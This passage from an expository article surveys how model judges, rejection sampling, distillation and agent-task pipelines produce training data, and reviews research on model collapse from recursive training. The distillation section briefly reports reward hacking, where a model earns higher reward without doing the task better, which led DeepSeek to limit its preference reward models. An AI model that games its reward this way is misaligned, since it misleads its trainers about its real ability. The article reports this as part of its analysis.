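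Anyone can read written principles, and a developer can change them without collecting new human labels. When answers became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles and saw an improvement. But what counts as "ethical" or "polite" in each case depends on the feedback model, and a reader can't tell from the 16 principles how it applies those words.

### Judges in current training

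*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared each pair four times. Judges can favour an answer for its position or length, so DeepSeek randomised the order and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. It also dropped pairs whose scores differed little on average. Because V3 supplied the labels, human preferences could affect them only through what V3 had learned from people, although DeepSeek presents its reward models as a way to capture those preferences.

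NVIDIA trains its judges partly on human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a large Qwen model from Alibaba to predict preferences and helpfulness scores. The training data included human votes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare models' answers, along with some synthetic safety data. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this type first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each one and ranks them.

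The choice of comparisons also affects what a model learns. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every pair of sampled answers to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 answers. For one of the teachers in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA instead compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and averages the judge's scores on separate criteria. This takes 16 comparisons rather than 120, but the reward depends partly on Gemma's answer. NVIDIA has released the judge for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so outsiders can test its preferences.

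### Sampling many answers and keeping the best

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five will usually solve it at least once in 16 attempts. If p is the chance of success in one independent attempt and n is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is about 97 per cent. A developer who can recognise the successful attempts can train the model on answers that are better than its usual ones. This is called rejection sampling. In the related best-of-n method, a reward model scores n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

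Both methods depend on the quality of the check. Checking against a reference answer lets a developer find solutions that the model reaches only occasionally. If the developer has only a reward model, they select the answers it scores highest, some of which may score well because of its mistakes.

DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build most of the fine-tuning data for R1. It sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It checked many of the answers with rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed responses that mixed languages or were hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that about three quarters of the final 804,745 examples were in mathematics (395,285) or programming (211,129), where answers are relatively easy to check.

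Reinforcement learning uses sampling in a similar way, but learns from the failures too. In group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a sampler that removes such groups. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves some of the time, so its current abilities help determine its next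 training data.

### One training record from start to finish

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that NVIDIA used to teach models to turn ordinary requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The paper's sample record begins with the request "List paid invoices." The table shows how such a record moves through the pipeline.

| Step | In the example | Who or what decides |
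|---|---|---|
| Define subjects, difficulty levels, SQL dialects and styles | The options include PostgreSQL and "intermediate" | Person |
| Draw one combination | PostgreSQL, intermediate | Program, at random |
| Write the request | "List paid invoices." | Model |
| Write the database description | A table of invoices with a customer and a status for each | Model |
| Write the query | SELECT invoice_id FROM invoices WHERE status = 'paid'; | Model |
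| Check the query against the rules of the dialect | Valid | Program |
| Score relevance and other qualities | Relevance: 4 | Five model judges |
| Set the standard for acceptance | Minimum scores | Person |
| Accept or reject the record | Accepted | Program, using the judges' scores |
| Save the request, query and database description | One training record | Program, in a format a person chose |

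A person can inspect a small preview and revise the design before the full run, but need not read any given record. The framework also lets an agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, design the dataset, so that a model makes even the first decision. The full run produced 300,000 candidates, and 96,500 survived. NVIDIA reports that the score on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, rose from 26.77 to 41.80 per cent.

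The program and the judges check for different errors. A program can confirm that the query is valid PostgreSQL, but the pipeline relies on the judges to decide whether the user meant "paid" to include partly paid invoices.

Developers can record these decisions with each example. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, an open-source library that attaches a log to every example. Each processing step adds its name, version, time and settings, and later steps cannot alter the entry. The library also keeps rejected examples with the reason for their rejection, so a developer can check whether a filter removes one kind of request too often.

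### Distilling reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. To obtain traces without paying people to write them, DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It used rules to reward the model for correct answers and for putting its working in the required place. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

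DeepSeek therefore created a small set of more readable examples, numbering in the thousands. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural conversational style. A model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred traces in the first person because users found them more engaging. It warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, since the style reflects the company's design choices and is not evidence of humanlike intelligence.

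After training on these examples, the model went through more reinforcement learning and then generated the reasoning part of the 804,745 examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned on the full set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. It used the preference-based reward models only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without doing the task better.

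*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how DeepSeek then distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by training them on the same roughly 800,000 samples. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, and concluded that smaller models trained this way might not even match distilled ones. This is probably because a weaker model finds fewer good solutions by itself, so reinforcement learning has less to reward. A teacher's traces let the model learn from solutions it would rarely have found.

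Other developers also adopted the recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. Unlike copying the recipe, distillation passes R1's text on to the student, including the conversational style that DeepSeek's annotators helped design. Checks on final answers can also miss faulty working that happens to end in the right number, and a student trained on the whole trace learns from that working too.

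### Tasks and tools for agents

A training task for an agent needs an instruction, an environment to act in, such as a code repository, a shop's database or a simulated office, and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a pipeline in which agents carry out every step. They propose realistic instructions, remove weak or duplicate ones, build an environment and a verifier script for each, have a separate model attempt the task, and repair any defects this reveals.

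Programming tasks often start from human work. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes building them from changes that programmers submitted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and from existing code into which a pipeline inserts bugs. For the inserted bugs, Alibaba generates a description of the problem and removes the test files that would reveal the answer. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Scale-SWE, a system in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement.

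Outside programming, developers often have to create the tools as well. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used models to generate, simulate and validate tools and to construct tasks. They released 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. Training Qwen3 models on the resulting records improved their scores on several tests, including some with real software services, though the researchers claim only that the skills may transfer to some real environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) instead generates 1,000 environments as working programs with databases. A program has a definite state, so an order the agent cancels stays cancelled, whereas a model simulating a shop could later treat the order as active.

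Developers can also fine-tune models on records of agents successfully completing tasks. To build one dataset, Greco and colleagues started with chains of four to eight linked facts in Wikidata, a public database. A model turned each chain into a question with the intermediate names disguised, and an agent searched the live web for the answer. From 50,000 starting points, the pipeline produced 24,000 questions and about 7,000 valid records averaging 12 tool calls each. NVIDIA used the records to train Nemotron 3 Super.

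### Who grades the agents

*MiMo-V2.6* describes large-scale grading in detail. In each training step, the model made about 25,000 attempts at 1,568 tasks, and grading took 12.7 per cent of the computing for the larger of the two models. Many programming tasks come from GitHub. When a task lacks an adequate description, a model writes one from the human programmer's solution. Xiaomi's employees also contribute requests from their daily work, and agents write the tests for these.

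Before using a programming task, Xiaomi has an agent attempt it four times. Another agent reads the attempts and judges whether each solution is correct. If that verdict disagrees with the test result, the task goes back for review, because the tests may have accepted a wrong solution or rejected a valid one. Xiaomi also runs the tests repeatedly to see whether the outcome changes.

Xiaomi grades office tasks with a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Code checks facts such as the value in a database, and models judge open-ended content. When preparing the rubrics, Xiaomi compares the verdicts of different judge models to find ambiguous criteria. During training, however, the grader is MiMo-V2.6 itself, as it was after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. This reliance is circular, so results on outside tests are more informative than the reward. On DeepSWE, a programming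 test, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training.

Xiaomi decided not to use models as judges for cybersecurity tasks because they could give different verdicts on the same answer. The agent must trigger a known software flaw, and a program accepts the attempt only if the crash is the right type and in the right place. This check depends on a recorded crash report, which most office tasks don't have.

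Models increasingly write the rubrics too. In *IterSynth* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 20 pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts and listed what distinguished them. It then merged the lists into at most five criteria for each of the agent's two roles, and these criteria guided the training reward.

The available comparisons suggest that such rubrics can work well. *Writer-R1* (2026) used 19,000 rubrics from a Qwen model to train a smaller model to write rubrics for new requests. When three DeepSeek models revised their texts with these rubrics, one scored the same as with human-curated rubrics (0.803) and the other two scored slightly higher (by 0.022 and 0.026). However, one of the three did worse on length.

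A second judge can show whether a gain depends on the first judge's preferences. *Autodata* (2026) compared 2,800 prompts created by an agent with the same number from a standard method descended from Self-Instruct. It trained a small Qwen model on each set, with a Kimi model as the judge. On 500 legal questions, Kimi scored the model trained on the agent's prompts at 0.393 and the other at 0.343. GPT-5 scored the same answers at 0.441 and 0.377. Because both judges gave the agent's prompts the higher score, it is less likely that the gain reflects only Kimi's preferences, but Kimi and GPT-5 could still share the same errors.

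### What people still write and check

People still supply many of the starting points. To train an agent for the semiconductor industry, *Micius-Flash* (2026) began with real work scenarios that experts had reviewed. A pipeline then turned these into interactive environments and multi-step tasks, with models generating most of the detail. Xiaomi starts with requests from its employees and tasks from licensed data vendors.

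Experts can also write the answers while a model writes the questions. Greco and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike took a large collection of database queries written by its analysts, removed duplicates and sensitive values, and had a model describe each query in ordinary language. A model fine-tuned on these pairs wrote valid queries 96 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its average score for meaning was 2.50 out of 5, against 2.35 for Claude, so its valid queries often did not quite match what the user needed.

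Existing human work can provide an independent check on what models write. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming competition problems whose official tests were not public, and had a model write programs that generated new tests. DeepSeek then ran those tests on solutions from human competitors, discarding tests that correct solutions failed and selecting those that exposed mistakes in incorrect ones.

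People still label some data directly. DeepSeek's annotators checked the reasoning that a model had added to some general answers, and NVIDIA trains its judge models partly on human votes. OpenAI's experienced professionals and Anthropic's crowd workers have similar roles. These people usually see only a small part of the data, so their influence depends on whether developers use their labels to set the standard for the models' decisions or only to add examples.

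Models are also getting better at research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step at difficult points 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

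## The view that repeated training on generated data degrades models

When one model's output trains the next, small errors can build up over many generations. The best-known warning about this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

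Suppose each model in a series writes made-up lists of bird sightings and is trained on the previous model's lists. In early collapse, the lists still look realistic but no longer include the rare corncrake, and in late collapse, nearly every entry is a robin.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The most important is *finite sampling*. Any dataset contains a limited number of examples, so some rare cases will be missing by chance. *Limited expressiveness* means a model can't represent the true pattern. If wing lengths form two bell curves and the model can fit only one, even unlimited data won't correct the error. *Imperfect learning* occurs when the training procedure misses a good solution the model could represent.

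These errors interact. A more flexible model may fit the true pattern better, but it may also fit more of the noise in its data.

### How a rare item disappears

Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse by itself. Suppose each model learns the frequency of every species exactly as it appears in its training list, which rules out the other two errors. If corncrakes have probability q, the chance that M independent draws include none is

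(1 − q)^M

If each entry in a list has probability q = 1/1000 of being a corncrake and the list has M = 1000 entries, the chance that it contains no corncrakes is about 37 per cent, even though the expected number is one. A model trained on a list without corncrakes gives them a probability of zero, so they never appear in later generated lists.

If the list does include some, their number Xₖ in generation k changes at random:

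Xₖ₊₁ ~ Binomial(M, Xₖ / M)

On average the number of corncrakes stays the same, but every run eventually ends with either no corncrakes or only corncrakes. Since the average share over many runs remains q, a fraction q of the runs must end with only corncrakes and the rest with none. The chance of eventual loss in this example is therefore 99.9 per cent. Common species are at risk too. Robins that make up 30 per cent of sightings still disappear in 70 per cent of runs, because only one species can remain at the end.

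This result holds for endless resampling, and developers will train only a limited number of generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast the loss happens. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it still occurs after k generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ/k)

The time it takes to lose a word thus grows roughly in proportion to how often people used it. A more exact formula from the same paper gives the following chances of loss for words that make up a small part of a large text:

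| Occurrences in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 14% |

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term *total collapse* for the complete loss of information about the original distribution. This takes far longer. Suresh and colleagues estimate that it would take on the order of a million generations with a million samples per generation. For large datasets, this argument therefore supports the prediction of early collapse much better than the prediction of late collapse. Even the early losses may be slower in a neural language model, because it gives some probability to phrases that never occurred in its training data.

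### How a bell curve narrows

For measurements such as wing lengths, Shumailov and colleagues study a model that fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each generation draws n values from the previous curve and estimates a new mean μ and variance σ² from them. If the data are one-dimensional, the steps are

μₖ₊₁ ~ N(μₖ, σₖ²/n)

σₖ₊₁² = σₖ² · χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1)

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ is a random number whose average is n − 1, so each generation multiplies the variance by a factor that averages 1. The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because gains and losses of the same percentage do not cancel out. A rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the starting amount. In a typical run, the variance after k generations is roughly exp(−k/(n − 1)) times its original value. After 100 generations, that is about 36 per cent with 100 values per generation and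 above 99.9 per cent with a million.

The mean also drifts from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit. This is an average over all possible runs, including rare ones in which the variance becomes very large. Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run, the mean moves less at each step as the variance shrinks, and it settles at some value. The fitted curve therefore usually ends up as a narrow spike centered away from the original mean.

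*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that tails become harder to cover as the number of dimensions grows, so one-dimensional examples may understate the problem. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) calls degradation inevitable, but it defines forgetting as any change in a model's predictions after training on its own output. This makes the conclusion true by definition and leaves open how large the change is.

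### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on text using OPT-125M, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. They did this for nine generations and repeated each experiment five times.

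When the researchers kept no original data for training, perplexity worsened by a reported 20 to 28 points. The paper's wording could also mean that perplexity ended up between 20 and 28, but then the later models would have beaten the one trained on real articles. The published chart, with a scale from 35 to 60, also fits the first reading. When the researchers mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at each generation, performance declined only slightly. However, this version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.

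More of the generated text became highly predictable to the first model, which was trained on real articles, but later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To rule out repetition as the cause of collapse, the researchers ran the experiment again with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity was twice as high as in the original experiment.

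The decoding method contributed to the degradation alongside finite sampling. The researchers generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods over-represent likely text even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can degrade within a few generations under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage sampling error alone would cause. In every generation, the prompts came from human-written articles, which probably kept the models closer to the original subject matter than free generation would have.

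### Image models and the preference for typical output

Developers often deliberately favour typical output, because it tends to look better. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, study how this preference affects models over several generations. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name they chose by analogy with mad cow disease. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, they trained each new model from scratch.

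A preference for typical output can be modelled on a bell curve by drawing each generation's samples with variance λσ² instead of the current variance σ², where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the variance falls to about 35 per cent of its original value in ten generations (0.9¹⁰), however many samples each generation contains. With unbiased sampling and 1,000 values per generation, it would typically still be about 99 per cent. Large datasets therefore protect against random sampling error but not against a consistent preference for typical output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

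The main experiments used StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing noise. When each model trained only on the previous one's unbiased output, quality and diversity fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces became more visible with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When sampling favoured typical images, the digits stayed legible but diversity fell faster, until the model produced little more than one version of each digit. A developer who checked only the quality of individual images could miss the loss of diversity.

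Alemohammad and colleagues also kept the original photographs in the training set and added generated faces from all previous generations. Quality and diversity still fell, but more slowly. This conflicts with several later studies, summarised in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), which found that the error stays bounded when developers add generated data to the original data.

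Adding new real data in every generation had a stronger effect. In simulations with bell curves and in an experiment with digits, performance levelled off instead of steadily worsening, and the level did not depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of generated data could help, because it carried over information from real data that earlier models had seen. With biased sampling, however, adding generated data beyond a certain limit did harm. The ratio of generated to real data at this limit shrank as more real data became available.

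Later work on image models distinguishes slowing degradation from preventing it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) counts degradation as prevented only if later generations of a model perform at least as well as the first. Earlier studies had achieved this only by adding outside information, such as fresh real data or a verifier. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) identifies another form of degradation, in which diffusion models increasingly memorise their training images instead of generalising from them.

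### How lost tails reduce the value of more data

Generated data can harm a model long before it collapses completely. Developers invest in larger datasets because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as the amount of data grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Tale of Tails* that this relationship breaks when the data is missing its tails, the rare examples, even after one round of training on generated data.

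Their simplest model assumes that the item of rank i in the data has a probability proportional to i^(−β), which is roughly how word frequencies behave. Each item has one correct answer, and the learner has unlimited memory but can answer only for items it has seen. If the learner trains on T items from a generator that produces only the k most common ones, its error on real items is roughly

E ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

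The first term falls as the dataset grows, but the second does not, because it reflects the real items that the generator never produces. For β = 3/2 and k = 10,000, the second term is 0.01, so, ignoring constant factors, no amount of generated data can reduce the error below about 1 per cent.

Developers create such a cut-off when they use *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability. A cut-off also arises by chance if the generator learned from limited data. With β = 3/2, a training set of a million real items includes items only up to a rank of about 10,000. If n generations of models each train on a sample of this size, the second term becomes about n times as large. Error in this mathematical model therefore grows steadily with the number of generations, even if no single generation looks like a failure.

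To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. The model was given the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, which were used to train the next model. After one generation, extra generated data was still useful, but less so than human text. After two generations, it was much less useful. In a second test, the researchers trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Models trained on generated answers failed to learn some divisors that models trained on the original data had learned.

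Replacing 2 per cent of the generated Wikipedia text with original text greatly reduced the damage. In the simple model, with any fixed share π of real data, the error starts falling again once the dataset reaches about k^β/π items. With the numbers above and π = 0.02, that is 50 million items. From then on, the error falls as if the learner had trained on only the real items. For tasks with several acceptable answers, such as writing text, the researchers expect a weaker recovery.

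Collecting more rare examples can also fill the gap, provided that they start at the level of rarity where the generated data stops. If the developer collects only much rarer cases, the items in between are still missing and the error levels off at the same value.

### Whether one synthetic item in 1,000 can do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d features, such as the price of a house from its size and age. The real data follow one linear rule with some random noise, and the synthetic data follow a different rule. If the dataset is large compared with the number of features, the error on real data is approximately

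E ≈ σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here n is the number of training items, σ² is the noise, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the two rules differ. More data reduces only the first term, so the error eventually stops falling unless p or c² is zero. Even one synthetic item in 1,000 can cause collapse in this sense.

The size of p makes a large difference. Suppose d = 100 and both σ² and c² equal 1. If 10 per cent of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to the same value when the dataset reaches 10,000 items. If 0.1 per cent is synthetic, the second term is 0.000001, and the two are equal at 100 million items. Language models train on trillions of tokens, but they also have billions of parameters, so we can't tell from this example when, if ever, they would reach such a plateau.

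The two papers reach different conclusions about mixing real and generated data because they assume different faults in the generated data. In the simple model of *A Tale of Tails*, generated data leaves out rare items but gives correct answers for the rest, so real data can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data gives systematically wrong answers, which conflict with the real ones. This second result also assumes that the synthetic share, and the difference between the rules that produce the real and synthetic answers, stay fixed as the dataset grows. It applies even without repeated generations of training. The researchers count any data that differs from the real distribution as synthetic, so unsuitable human data would have the same effect.

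Their text experiment trained GPT-2 models with at least 124 million parameters on simple children's stories. A GPT-2 model wrote the synthetic stories, but the "original" stories were also model-written, by an open model called Mixtral. The experiment therefore measures how far a weaker model's text departs from a stronger model's. Moderate amounts of the GPT-2 stories slowed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not report reaching one.

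Among models with 12, 18 and 24 layers trained only on the GPT-2 stories, the larger models did better below about 10 billion tokens but worse above about 30 billion, perhaps because they copied the flaws in the stories more closely.

### Collapse as cultural evolution

Statistical theories predict that rare things disappear first, but they don't explain what happens to grammar. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) turn to research on *iterated learning*, in which each person learns a language from the previous person's output. In these experiments, languages become easier to learn, but they can lose distinctions people need to communicate unless participants also have to make themselves understood.

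The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, over ten generations. They started with 50,000 passages of mostly human text. Each generation produced 50,000 passages for the next, but training always restarted from the original model, so errors could carry over only through the data. They ran each condition five times.

In the LLaMA runs, the rarest quarter of the tracked sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while purely grammatical ones lasted 8.7. The use of irregular English verb forms fell by 42.7 per cent. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", but the much more common "went" still survived in most cases in the tenth. German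 and Turkish word forms also became more regular.

Simple resampling would also remove rare forms first, so the stronger evidence for the cultural account comes from *compositionality*, how far sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The farmer sold a horse to the miller" both describe a transfer and name the giver, the object and the recipient in the same order. Guo and colleagues measured compositionality by how closely differences in meaning matched differences in form. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A steady loss of information would not obviously produce the initial rise. To check whether the models were only cleaning up irregularities, the researchers also started with artificially regular text, and the rise was much smaller, from 0.52 to 0.54. The evidence for the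 theory is therefore suggestive but not decisive. The researchers also tested compositionality only in English.

Discarding a random 30 per cent of the generated passages in each generation helped little, and compositionality still fell to 0.33. When a larger LLaMA model instead scored the passages on question answering, logical consistency and summarisation, and the lowest-scoring 30 per cent were discarded, compositionality was 0.48 in the tenth generation. A check with a scoring model from a different family supported this result. Even with this filter, the use of irregular verb forms fell by 15.3 per cent.

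## The view that keeping real data prevents the damage

In the experiments that show the worst degradation, researchers train each new model only on the previous model's output, so only the first model trains on human data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that discarding the old data causes the damage. They compare a *replace* set-up, in which each generation's output takes the place of the old dataset, with an *accumulate* set-up, in which the output is added to the old dataset and the original human data is kept. The *accumulate* set-up is closer to how the web grows, since new pages rarely replace old ones.

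If the lists of bird sightings accumulated, the tenth model would train on the human list and nine generated ones. Only 10 per cent of its data would be human, and that share would keep falling with later models, but the theory predicts that the error would barely rise.

### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this for linear regression with d features. The first model learns from T examples whose labels follow a true linear rule plus random noise of variance σ². Each model then writes new labels for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from them. The expected error after n generations is

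replace: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulate: E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first factor is the error of the model trained only on the original labels. Under replacement, every generation adds this error again. Under accumulation, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the dataset, so their noise shifts the fitted rule only 1/i as much. Because the error is a squared distance, their contribution shrinks to 1/i². The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow.

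Some of this advantage could come from having more data, so the researchers also consider an intermediate case. In generation i, the developer discards the old data but generates a dataset i times the original size. Generation i then adds 1/i of the first model's error, and the total error grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
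|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that training on purely synthetic data can also keep the error bounded if the dataset grows faster than linearly. When the task is to estimate a mean, for example, doubling the dataset in each generation keeps the error within twice that of the first model. But after 20 doublings, the dataset is about a million times its original size. Keeping the human data preserves the same information with far less data.

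The result also extends beyond regression under certain conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study models fit by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Later models stay close to the truth even as the human share approaches zero, provided that the probabilities the model assigns change smoothly with the parameters, a few other standard conditions hold, and each generation has a large enough sample. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of generations.

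Barzilai and Shamir also construct models for which accumulation fails. In one case, the first model is an excellent approximation, but the second has a fixed chance of being bad, even though all the original data remains in the training set. They believe, but do not prove, that neural networks mostly satisfy the guarantee's conditions, at least approximately. *Position* (2025) adds that some versions of the guarantee also require the rate at which AI generates data to grow no faster than linearly.

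### Experiments with stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on language models using TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In every generation, they trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch and had each one write a new dataset as large as the original. When the new data replaced the old, the loss on held-out original stories rose for every model size, and by the eighth generation the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the new data was added to the old, the loss stayed level or fell.

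Accumulation gives later models more text and more training steps, so the researchers also tried purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, as the regression theory predicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the original dataset was not human data. The experiment supports keeping the original dataset, but simple stories are a weak test of whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

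The researchers found a similar pattern with a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, its loss stayed roughly level under accumulation. Under replacement, it rose sharply in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little.

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild it, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models eventually produced almost the same face every time. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, and the error rose slowly with each generation. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset,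 in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

### Accumulating data without training on all of it

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each generation. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third set-up, *accumulate-subsample*, which keeps all the data in a growing pool but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

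They compared the three set-ups on five tasks: fitting bell curves, linear regression, pre-training on TinyStories, fine-tuning language models, and kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump over each data point. On all five, the loss with subsampling was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, while the loss with replacement typically kept rising.

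Under subsampling, the damage can level off because each model's output is only a small part of the pool from which later models draw, which limits the effect of a poor model produced by an unlucky sample. However, each model sees fewer original examples. If every generation adds 12,500 examples and each model trains on 12,500, the sample for the hundredth model contains only about 125 original ones.

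For a bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues calculate exactly how much diversity full accumulation loses. If each generation adds n values, the expected variance approaches this fraction of the original:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

That is 84 per cent for n = 10, 98.4 per cent for n = 100 and 99.8 per cent for n = 1,000. Under replacement, the variance eventually shrinks to zero in all three cases. Under accumulation, the expected squared error of the mean also levels off, and for large n it approaches π²/6 times the first model's error, the same factor as in regression.

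The fine-tuning experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are much larger than the models in the TinyStories experiments. They used about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset for instruction following. Over ten generations, accumulation again avoided the deterioration that occurred under replacement.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the mix of real and synthetic examples to see whether the number of real examples or their share matters more. Both affected the loss, but the number explained more of the variation (an R² of 0.59, against 0.34 for the share). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. This threshold comes from one small model and one dataset, so other developers can't assume it applies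 to theirs. But the test shows that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that synthetic data will improve a model.

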